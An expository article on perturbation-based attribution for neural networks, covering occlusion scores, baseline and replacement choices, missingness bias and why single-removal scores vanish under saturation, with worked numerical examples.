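# Perturbation-based attribution for neural networks and the saturation problem

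## What perturbation attribution measures

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Each method alters part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The result is a score for each part of the input. People use these scores to find which region of a photograph led to a label, which words led a classifier to mark a film review as negative, or which letters in a stretch of DNA matter to a predicted protein binding site. The simplest version, called occlusion or leave-one-out, removes one part at a time.

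For attribution, a trained network is a function $f$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ to a single number $f(x)$. An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand numbers, and $f(x)$ is the one being explained. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. The $x_i$ are the features, which can be any units the user chooses to score, such as pixels, image patches, words, sentences or DNA bases. An attribution is a list of numbers $R_1, \dots, R_N$, where $R_i$ represents how much feature $i$ contributed to $f(x)$ on this input.

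The baseline is the value that stands for a feature's absence, or a whole input with every feature at that value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that current architectures offer no way to remove a feature without retraining, so one has to simulate its absence with an ordinary value such as zero or black. A black pixel is then ambiguous, because it may stand for a missing pixel or may simply be black. A feature already at its baseline therefore scores exactly zero, whatever its role.

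### The single-removal score

The score for feature $i$ is the output on the full input minus the output with that feature alone at its baseline $b_i$:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i]})$$

A positive score means that the output falls when the feature is removed, so the feature supported that output. A negative score means that the output rises. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

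The score works best on a linear model. An example is $f(x) = 2 + 3x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 4x_3$, with the input $(2, 6, 1)$ and a baseline of zero for every feature.

| Input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6, 1), the full input | 7 | |
| (0, 6, 1) | 1 | $R_1 = 7 - 1 = 6$ |
| (2, 0, 1) | 4 | $R_2 = 7 - 4 = 3$ |
| (2, 6, 0) | 11 | $R_3 = 7 - 11 = -4$ |
| (0, 0, 0), the baseline | 2 | |

The scores sum to 5, which equals the total gap between the output on the full input and the output on the baseline (7 − 2). Attributions that always sum to the total gap satisfy completeness. Completeness holds here because every other term appears in both forward passes and cancels, so each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, $a_i(x_i - b_i)$. The distance matters as much as the weight. Changing the second feature's baseline from 0 to 4 lowers its score from 3 to 1.

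Removing the first two features together lowers the output from 7 to −2, and this fall of 9 is the sum of their separate scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that scores add up this way for every group of features if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. Curvature alone does not break this additivity. For the nonlinear function $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, removing both features changes the output by exactly the sum of the two single removals, because neither feature changes the effect of the other. When features do interact, removing a group together can change the output by more or less than the sum of its single removals.

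Neural networks are nonlinear, so their scores need not add up to the total change in output. For example, if $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 3)$, removing either feature lowers the output from 6 to 0. The scores therefore sum to 12, although removing both features lowers the output by only 6. The sum can also be too small, because under saturation the scores of features that clearly matter can vanish. The linear case is therefore best used as a calibration check for one's code, not as a guide to how the scores behave on a deep network.

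### The procedure

Computing the scores takes six steps.

1. Fix the output. For a classifier this means picking a class. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that the class with the highest probability is the right target for finding out what mattered to the prediction, while a different class shows whether the input holds evidence for or against that alternative.
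2. Divide the input into features.
3. Choose the replacement value for each feature.
4. Run the unperturbed input once and store $f(x)$.
5. For each feature, take a fresh copy of the original input, put the baseline in place of that feature alone, and run the network. The copy has to be fresh, or the removals pile up and later scores describe an input already full of holes.
6. Subtract each perturbed output from the stored one.

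With $N$ features this comes to $N + 1$ forward passes, a cost that soon matters for large inputs.

On images, the feature is usually a square patch, and the scores form a heat map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the standard scan, in which a grey square moves across the picture in fixed steps, left to right and top to bottom. *Grad-CAM* (2016) treats regions where masking lowers the class score as evidence for the class. Regions where masking raises the score may contain another class that is easily confused with it.

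Published code does not always compute the plain difference. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) computes the relative drop, $1 - f(\text{masked})/f(x)$, adds it to every pixel under the mask, and finally divides the whole map by its sum. This last step removes the scale, so an image whose probability is halved by the worst mask can produce the same map as one whose probability falls by only a thousandth. The raw differences are needed to tell whether the features mattered at all, rather than just which mattered most.

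### Where the method came from

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier's output depended on the object in a picture or only on its surroundings. They took an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, slid a grey square over test images, and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

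They concluded that the network does localise objects. They print three pictures as evidence and don't report how often the pattern holds, so the experiment is better read as a demonstration of the technique than as a measured result about classifiers.

In the same scans, Zeiler and Fergus recorded both the class probability and the activity of one fifth-layer feature map, a grid of hidden units that respond to the same pattern at different places. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The same perturbations gave two different attribution maps because the measured quantities were different.

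Zhou and Troyanskaya (2015), in *Predicting effects of noncoding variants with deep learning-based sequence model*, applied single removal to DNA. Their network, DeepSEA, takes a stretch of 1,000 bases and predicts 919 properties of its chromatin (DNA together with the proteins that package it), such as whether a particular protein binds. Because DNA has no blank letter to serve as a baseline, they used in-silico mutagenesis, swapping each base in turn for each of the three alternatives. They then compared the predictions for the 3,000 altered sequences with the original prediction. According to the review *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction*, they expressed the effect of each swap as a log2 fold change, so each doubling counts as one unit.

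Swapping a base for each of the three alternatives gives three scores per position. *CROTON*, a system that predicts the results of CRISPR gene editing, keeps them all in a matrix of four bases by 60 positions. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) reduced them to two in *Basset*, whose network predicts which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in 164 cell types. The loss score is the largest fall in the network's output that any swap at a position causes, and the gain score is the largest rise. In one region that is open in embryonic stem cells, high loss scores marked the binding motif of a protein complex called AP-1, and laboratory binding data for two of its members were consistent with this. Across the genome, loss scores correlated with evolutionary conservation at only 0.188. With that many positions, the correlation is certainly not due to chance, but it is weak, and a base that matters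 to the network's output need not be conserved.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied language networks by zeroing whole words, single dimensions of word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network), and hidden units in the middle layers. Their score is the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label, averaged over examples. For a network trained to grade the sentiment of film-review sentences, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104.

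A figure like that needs some care. The negative log-probability is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, and the score divides by it. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 gives a score of about 68, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 gives exactly 1. (The formula as printed also has the opposite sign to the scores in their tables, so anyone who reimplements it should check which way round the subtraction runs.)

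Li and colleagues used negative scores to find model errors. Erasing "revelatory" from the negatively labeled sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" improved the prediction, giving the word a score of −0.90. By sorting words by negative score, they found whole classes of error, including errors on praise inside a concession and on sentiment words that merely describe the plot.

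### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods that work by removing features and found that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent, and the researchers mixed them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

The first choice turns $f$ into a function $F(x_S)$ that gives an output when only the features in some subset $S$ are present. Occlusion does this by setting the other features to zero. Other methods average over plausible values or train a separate network without the missing features, and retraining can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature matters. Li and colleagues found that dimension 31 of the GloVe word vectors dominated the scores on almost all their tasks. When they removed it and retrained, dimension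 26 became dominant, but when they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not drop. The original network relied heavily on a dimension that the task did not require. A score from removing one feature from a fixed network measures only this reliance.

The second choice is which number $u(S)$ to track as features are added or removed. It may be the prediction, $F(x_S)$, or a loss that compares the prediction with the true label, for one input or for a whole dataset. Li and colleagues scored words against the correct label. If they had tracked the class that the network wrongly predicted, "revelatory" would presumably have scored positive, as a word that supported the prediction. The same word in the same sentence can therefore correctly receive opposite signs, depending on which number is tracked.

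The third choice is how to boil $u$ down to one number per feature, given that $N$ features have $2^N$ subsets. Writing $D$ for the set of all features, single removal uses

$$R_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

and its mirror image, the single-addition score, starts from the baseline and puts in one feature:

$$A_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$$

Other summaries use many subsets of features. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features to the baseline. A surrogate model is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to the outputs on many perturbed inputs. Some methods return a small set of features instead of scores. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross show that single-removal scores and Shapley values are equal for a linear model with a zero baseline.

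In Covert and colleagues' scheme, occlusion replaces features with zeros, examines the model's prediction, and scores each feature by removing it individually. The third choice deserves the most suspicion. It tests each feature only with every other feature present, so the score omits any effect the feature would have when others are also removed.

### Gradients and access to the network

A gradient also measures how the output responds to a feature, but for an infinitesimal change. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $C$ is the capital after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, removing the first lowers the capital by 105,000 dollars, while removing the second lowers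 it by 10,000. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders even though the model is linear. The right method depends on whether the goal is to decide what to change next (the gradient) or to credit what is already there (removal).

With a zero baseline the two quantities have an exact relation:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_i \to \alpha x_i} d\alpha$$

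The single-removal score is the feature's value times the average gradient as that feature alone increases from zero to its actual value. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6, but the average gradient from 0 to 3 is 3, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9, the full output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the same distinction between a partial derivative and a ratio of finite differences.

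Perturbation-based attribution needs only the network's outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires differentiating through its layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) counts this as an advantage of occlusion, which requires no access to the model's structure, weights or gradients. Occlusion can therefore be applied to a model behind a remote interface, provided that the interface accepts altered inputs and returns the output being explained. Two networks with identical outputs on every input also get identical scores, however differently they compute those outputs, a property that Ancona and colleagues list as implementation invariance. Erasing hidden units, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, is an exception because it requires access to the network's internals.

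## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

A single-removal score depends on how much of the input counts as one feature and what replaces that feature when it is removed. The network does not determine either choice. In their 2019 paper on Shapley values, Ancona and colleagues treat both as settings of the method and warn that they can heavily affect the explanation.

### The size of a feature

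A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into single pixels, square patches or segments. It has 50,176 pixels, and the three colour values of each are normally replaced together. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 patches. Segments, or superpixels, are groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours, so their edges tend to follow the outlines of objects, whereas squares cut across them. Segments vary in size, however, and a large one can score high simply because it covers more of the picture.

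In their 2017 comparison of attribution methods, Ancona and colleagues covered parts of the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes. Only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject, because a small patch leaves most of the evidence visible. A 16-by-16-pixel patch covers about half a percent of the picture. If it hides a dog's left eye, the network still receives the right eye, the ears, the muzzle and the coat, and the probability of "dog" hardly changes. A square as large as the head removes all of these, and the probability falls. Larger patches therefore partly solve the problem of redundant evidence, but they give a coarser map.

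The smallest region one can remove from an image is a single pixel. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, consider this too small, because an object with one pixel missing is still easy to identify. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, measured a change in the output of the image classifier AlexNet when they removed single pixels, though they had expected none. The network was especially sensitive to some pixels, but the researchers found the positive and negative signs hard to interpret at this scale. Windows of 10 by 10 pixels gave them a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The coarse maps were not simple averages of the fine ones, so each patch size needs its own run.

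Language networks read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Removing one fragment often leaves enough of a word for the network to guess the rest, so the word is usually the better unit to remove. Removing a word means replacing all of its tokens together, including every number in their vectors. Sentences suit long documents, where single words rarely matter alone, but a sentence's score does not show which part of it mattered.

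Some text should not be treated as a feature. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used some datasets that pair a document with a query about it. They never removed words from the query, because the query determines how the network should process the document.

For DNA, the choice is between single bases and motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to. Swapping one base at a time shows which bases within a motif matter, while replacing the whole motif shows what it contributes as a unit. Ancona and colleagues tested attribution methods on sequences of 200 bases, using a network trained to detect patterns such as GATAA. A user who doesn't know where such a pattern is can slide a five-base window along the sequence, which gives 196 overlapping features.

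### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be all the features except $i$, and let $f_{\setminus i}(x)$ be the output when feature $i$ is absent. The score for feature $i$ is $R_i = f(x) - f_{\setminus i}(x)$, so it depends on how we define $f_{\setminus i}(x)$.

A fixed replacement inserts one chosen value:

$$f_{\setminus i}(x) = f(x_{\setminus i}, b_i)$$

A marginal replacement averages the output over the values that the feature takes across the dataset, whatever the rest of this input looks like:

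$$f_{\setminus i}(x) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v)\, f(x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

A conditional replacement averages over the values that are plausible given the rest of this input:

$$f_{\setminus i}(x) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

Fixed, marginal and conditional replacements can give the same feature very different scores. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The network returns the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and the input is (1, 1). With a fixed replacement of 0, the first feature scores 1 − 0 = 1. A marginal replacement is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A conditional replacement is always 1, because the second feature determines the missing value, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

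Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their mathematical survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the features are independent. (Some models are exceptions, such as one that returns a constant.) When they disagree, neither is simply wrong. The conditional version uses only inputs that occur in the data, but in the example it gives zero attribution to the only feature the network uses. The fixed and marginal versions reveal the network's dependence on that feature, but only by running the network on (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

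### Constants, blur, shuffling and deletion

Zero is the most common fixed replacement value. Ancona and colleagues justify it with a network that has no additive biases and whose nonlinear functions return zero for zero. Given an all-zero input, such a network outputs zero for every class. With biases, the output is often still near zero, so they consider the choice reasonable, although arbitrary. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues object that this reasoning does not cover an input with only some parts masked, as in single removal.

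The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Ancona and colleagues scaled their photographs to the range from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey. If the preprocessing subtracts the dataset mean, zero is the mean colour. An advantage of using the mean is that it gives the same score as a marginal replacement when the model is linear in the feature. But the mean may be a value that no real input takes, like 0.5 for the features in the example above.

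When a constant replaces the removed feature, a feature already at that value scores zero, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a picture shows a black cat against a white wall, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A simple detector measures the contrast between the wall and the cat, $f(x) = x_{\text{wall}} - x_{\text{cat}}$, and outputs 1 for this picture.

| Baseline | Score of the cat | Score of the wall |
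|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 − (1 − 0) = 0 | 1 − (0 − 0) = 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 − (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | 1 − (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 |
| White (1) | 1 − (1 − 1) = 1 | 1 − (1 − 0) = 0 |

With a black baseline, the cat scores zero and the wall gets all the credit, while a white baseline reverses the two scores. The detector is linear, and the scores in every row sum to the total gap of 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal that the result depends on the baseline. Running the attribution again with a contrasting baseline reveals this dependence.

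Blurring a region removes its detail but keeps its colours and rough layout, so no foreign colour or hard edge appears. But blurring also leaves information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what an image showed after blurring all of it. An object the network depends on may therefore get a low attribution score when it is blurred.

Noise erases more, and it has no uniform colour that could match the feature's. However, photographs rarely contain pixel-by-pixel noise, and a single draw can change the output by chance, so one has to average over several draws. Sequences can be shuffled instead. Shuffling the bases in a stretch of DNA breaks up its motifs but keeps its composition, so the score does not reflect a change in the share of G and C. A shuffle occasionally creates a new motif by accident, so one has to average over several shuffles too.

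Deletion avoids the need for a filler, but few inputs allow it. Deleting a word from a sentence leaves a shorter sequence of words, though it may be ungrammatical. Deleting a base from DNA shifts every later base by one position and leaves a fixed-length input one base short. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, cannot accept an image with a hole. A vision transformer can accept one because it cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens. Jain and colleagues drop the tokens of the missing region and keep the original positions of the rest.

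The direct way to do marginal replacement is to fill the removed part with samples from other inputs. These samples are real content, but they may clash with their surroundings or add evidence for another class. Generative infilling does conditional replacement by using a second model to predict the missing part from the rest of the input. It produces the most natural inputs, but the second model's errors affect the score, and a very good model may restore what the user removed.

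### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues developed the best-known early version of infilling for images, called prediction difference analysis. They started from a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which removes one feature at a time and averages over its marginal distribution. For images, this ignores how heavily a pixel's colour depends on its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore removed whole windows of pixels and sampled their contents from a distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels.

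1. Choose a class $c$ and store its probability on the full image, $p(c \mid x)$.
2. Place a window $w$ of 10 by 10 pixels on the image, inside a larger patch of 14 by 14. The 96 pixels of the patch that lie outside the window are the context.
3. Draw ten fillings for the window from a multivariate normal distribution, which describes the averages and correlations of neighbouring pixels, conditioned on the context.
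4. Paste each filling into a fresh copy of the image, run the network, and average the ten probabilities. The average is the estimate of $p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})$.
5. Compute the weight of evidence for the window:

$$\mathrm{WE}_w = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

6. Add this number to the running total of every pixel in the window. Move the window and repeat until it has covered every position.
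7. Divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that contained it.

The weight of evidence compares odds, so equal drops in probability can count differently. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the odds from 9:1 to 1:1 and counts as 3.17. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces them from 99:1 to 9:1 and counts as 3.46, although the probability falls much less. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 would make the logarithm infinite, so the researchers first replace $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes.

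With this method, a window scores high only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues compared it with marginal sampling, which pastes in patches from the same location in other images. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object, while the marginal maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. The researchers judged this by eye on a few pictures, and a map that follows an object's outline does not necessarily explain the network better.

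Researchers also disagree about whether the extra work is worthwhile. Ancona and colleagues rejected the method as a benchmark because it is extremely slow and, in their judgement, only slightly better than a fixed baseline. They also thought it could work only on images, where neighbouring features correlate strongly. Language models have since made the same approach possible for text, and Hase and colleagues included it in their comparison.

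### Inputs unlike anything in training

Covering part of a lawn in an image with a black square hides some grass, but it also adds four straight edges and a colour that lawns do not have. If the training data included no images like this, the network's output changes both because the grass is missing and because the square is present. The attribution score does not separate these two effects, which is known as the off-distribution problem.

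Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias, and they measured it on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. From each photograph they removed more and more 16-by-16 patches, in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

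As the black patches accumulated, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Depending on which patches were missing from a picture of a flatworm, the ResNet labelled it a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the transformer labelled it a flatworm or a sea slug. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that the masking mattered more than the lost content. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the ResNet's new labels had little connection to the original ones in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.

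Changing the filler did not solve the problem. The dataset mean, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very large patches also reduced it, and the bias was similar for segments and squares. The transformer was less affected than the ResNet even when patches were blacked out, but it was affected less still when tokens were dropped, so dropping tokens explains only part of its advantage.

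These experiments removed many patches at once, and 75 of the 196 are missing in the additional examples that Jain and colleagues print. Computing a single-removal score changes only one patch, which keeps the image much closer to the original photograph, so the results apply most directly to methods that mask large random parts of the image. They still matter for single removal, because the usual way to counter redundancy is to remove more of the image.

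Hase and colleagues dispute the common account of the problem, arguing that for a particular trained network, the output unambiguously fell because someone replaced the feature. In their view, asking what would have happened if the network had been trained on inputs with the feature replaced means asking about a different network. They object to off-distribution inputs for another reason, which is that people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its data, and these inputs violate that expectation.

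Replacing an input with something the network never saw in training can make the attribution scores depend on the random seed. Suppose a network is trained to rate the sentiment of single words, and each word is scored by replacing it with the mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The score is the network's output for the word minus its output for the mask token. Because the mask token never appeared in the training data, the output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and the training settings. A different seed could therefore raise or lower all the scores together, and a mildly positive word could get a negative score even though the network had learned the same thing about it.

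Hase and colleagues tested which replacements reduce accuracy least. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in SST-2 is to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. They took a smaller fall as a sign that the input was closer to the training data.

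The two best replacements were the mask token and an attention mask, which stops the network from drawing on the removed tokens. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and up to 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, replacing token vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa.

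Generative infilling was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, which is surprising because its replacements should look the most natural. But accuracy may be a poor measure of how natural an input looks. If a language model fills the gap in a positive review, "the film was ...", with "dull", a classifier that labels the new text negative is correct about that text but is scored as wrong. The low accuracy could therefore come from the changed content even if the input looks ordinary.

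Their remedy changes the network instead of the replacement. During training, they add a second copy of each input with randomly chosen tokens removed. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements, but lowered ordinary test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The remedy doesn't help explain a network already in service, because retraining produces a different network.

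In 2026, Sarpong and Commey argued that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposed a ten-item checklist for publishing those assumptions along with the heat map or ranking. A report of perturbation scores should include the feature unit, the replacement and the number of samples, because another person cannot reproduce or judge the scores without them.

### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest sign that the baseline is affecting an attribution is a ranking that changes when the baseline does. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, a surrogate method that switches random sets of patches on and off. They ran it with eight baseline colours and measured the overlap between the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly because its patches were removed by dropping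 tokens, which involves no colour, so the agreement does not show that the rankings are correct. For anyone repeating the test, two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches on average.

Removing the top-ranked features should also change the prediction sooner than removing random ones. Jain and colleagues tested this by removing the top-ranked patches and recording how soon the prediction changed. The ResNet's own LIME ranking changed its prediction about as quickly as a random ranking or rankings computed for two other networks. The transformer's prediction changed fastest under its own ranking. When removing random patches does as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones, the filler is probably causing most of the damage.

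It helps to store the most probable class for every altered input as well as the probability of the target class. If the network classifies many different photographs as mazes and crosswords once they are masked, it is responding to the mask. Running the network on the baseline alone is another quick check. If it makes a confident prediction for a blank image, the baseline is not neutral, and if a fully blurred image keeps its original label, the blur has removed too little.

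A feature may score exactly zero because it already had the baseline's value, as when a black patch covers a black cat, so zero scores should be checked against the input. Patch size needs a separate check because a poorly chosen size can give the same map under every baseline. If doubling the patch width moves the high scores from scattered background to the main object, the smaller patches were leaving enough of the object visible for the network to classify it.

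## Why the score falls to zero once the output has saturated

A large patch can reveal an object that small patches miss because it removes several pieces of evidence at once. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with only two features to show why removing them one at a time can fail. Their example illustrates saturation, the state in which further evidence no longer changes the output.

### A network with a ceiling

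The network has two features, $i_1$ and $i_2$, one hidden unit $h$ and one output $y$:

$$h = \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

If neither feature is negative, this is the same as $y = \min(1, i_1 + i_2)$. The output rises with the sum of the features until the sum reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the forward passes give these values:

| Input | $1 - i_1 - i_2$ | $h$ | $y$ |
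|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the full input | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0), the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so each feature scores 1 − 1 = 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The two features together produce the whole output, yet each gets the same score as a feature with no connection to it.

The second column shows where the effect disappears. Removing $i_1$ raises $1 - i_1 - i_2$ from −1 to 0, so the change reaches the hidden unit. But the hidden unit returns 0 for both values, so nothing after it changes.

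The zeros are correct measurements. As long as $i_2$ is present, the output is the same with or without $i_1$, and the same holds for $i_2$ when $i_1$ is present. A single-removal score measures whether the output depends on a feature when all the others are present, so a zero does not show that the feature contributed nothing.

### How the scores stop updating

The scores do not vanish all at once. Suppose $i_2$ stays at 0.4 while $i_1$ increases:

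| $i_1$ | Output | Score of $i_1$ | Score of $i_2$ | Sum of scores | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Until $i_1$ reaches 0.6, the network is linear and each feature's score equals its value. After that, the output stays at 1. Removing $i_1$ would lower the output to 0.4, so its score stays at 0.6 however large $i_1$ becomes. The score of $i_2$ falls from 0.4 to 0 as $i_1$ grows, although neither $i_2$ nor the output changes.

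A short formula covers both effects. Let $s$ be the sum of all the features. Once $s$ is at least 1, the surplus $s - 1$ is the amount of evidence beyond what the output needs. Removing a feature lowers the output only by the part of its value that exceeds this surplus:

$$R_i = \max\big(0,\ x_i - (s - 1)\big)$$

Increasing $i_1$ by 0.1 raises both $i_1$ and the surplus by 0.1, so the score of $i_1$ stays the same. The score of $i_2$ falls because the surplus grows while $i_2$ doesn't change.

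The formula also works for more than two features. Five features of 0.2 each bring the sum to exactly 1, and each scores 0.2. Adding a sixth feature of 0.2 creates a surplus of 0.2, and all six scores drop to 0. In a network like this, a picture can therefore produce a clear heat map when it has barely enough evidence for its label and a blank one when it has plenty.

### The path behind a single removal

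By the identity from Ancona and colleagues in the first section, the score of $i_1$ is its value times the average gradient as it alone rises from zero:

$$R_1 = i_1 \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial i_1}(\alpha i_1,\ i_2)\, d\alpha$$

At the input (1, 1), the path for $i_1$ runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The output is already at its maximum when $i_2 = 1$, so it stays constant along this path and the average gradient is 0. The same is true for $i_2$, whose path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

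When $i_2$ is 0.4, the path for $i_1$ starts at (0, 0.4), below the ceiling. The gradient is 1 until $i_1$ reaches 0.6 and 0 after that. If $i_1$ ends at 1, the average gradient is 0.6 and the score is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If it ends at 1.5, more of the path is flat, so the average gradient drops to 0.4 and the score is 1.5 × 0.4, also 0.6.

The inputs between (0, 0) and (1, 1) form a square. The output slopes upwards only in the lower left half, where the two features sum to less than 1. Removing one feature moves the input from (1, 1) along the top or right edge, where the output is constant. The input reaches the sloped region only if both features decrease, as they do when integrated gradients moves along the diagonal.

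Ancona and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trained convolutional network with sigmoid units. They ranked the pixels in an image of a handwritten zero by single-removal score and by integrated gradients, then removed pixels in the order of each ranking. At first the output changed faster under the single-removal ranking, but after about 20 pixels the total change was larger under the integrated-gradients ranking.

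The two rankings differed most in the empty middle of the zero, which integrated gradients ranked as important and single removal did not. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each of these pixels has little effect alone, but deleting several together lowers the output. This is a possible explanation of one image, so the result fits the redundancy account but does not prove it.

### Gradients saturate in more cases than removals do

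The word "saturation" also describes a failure of gradients, which is a separate problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single feature:

$$F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output $F(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat beyond that. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a gradient-based attribution gives the only feature a score of 0. Removing the feature gives the correct score, $F(2) - F(0) = 1$. The path identity gives the same score. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

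(Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, repeat this example but print an attribution of 2 for integrated gradients. With one feature, that method also averages the gradient from 0 to 2, so the correct value is 1. The printed figure would require a gradient of 1 along the whole path.)

When only one feature differs from the baseline, removing it produces the baseline itself, so its score always equals the total gap. Removal fails to register a saturated feature only when other features keep the output up. The two-feature network shows the difference, depending on its input:

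| Network and input | Gradients | Single-removal scores | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ at 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$ at (2, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| $y$ at (1, 0.4) | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 1 |
| $y$ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

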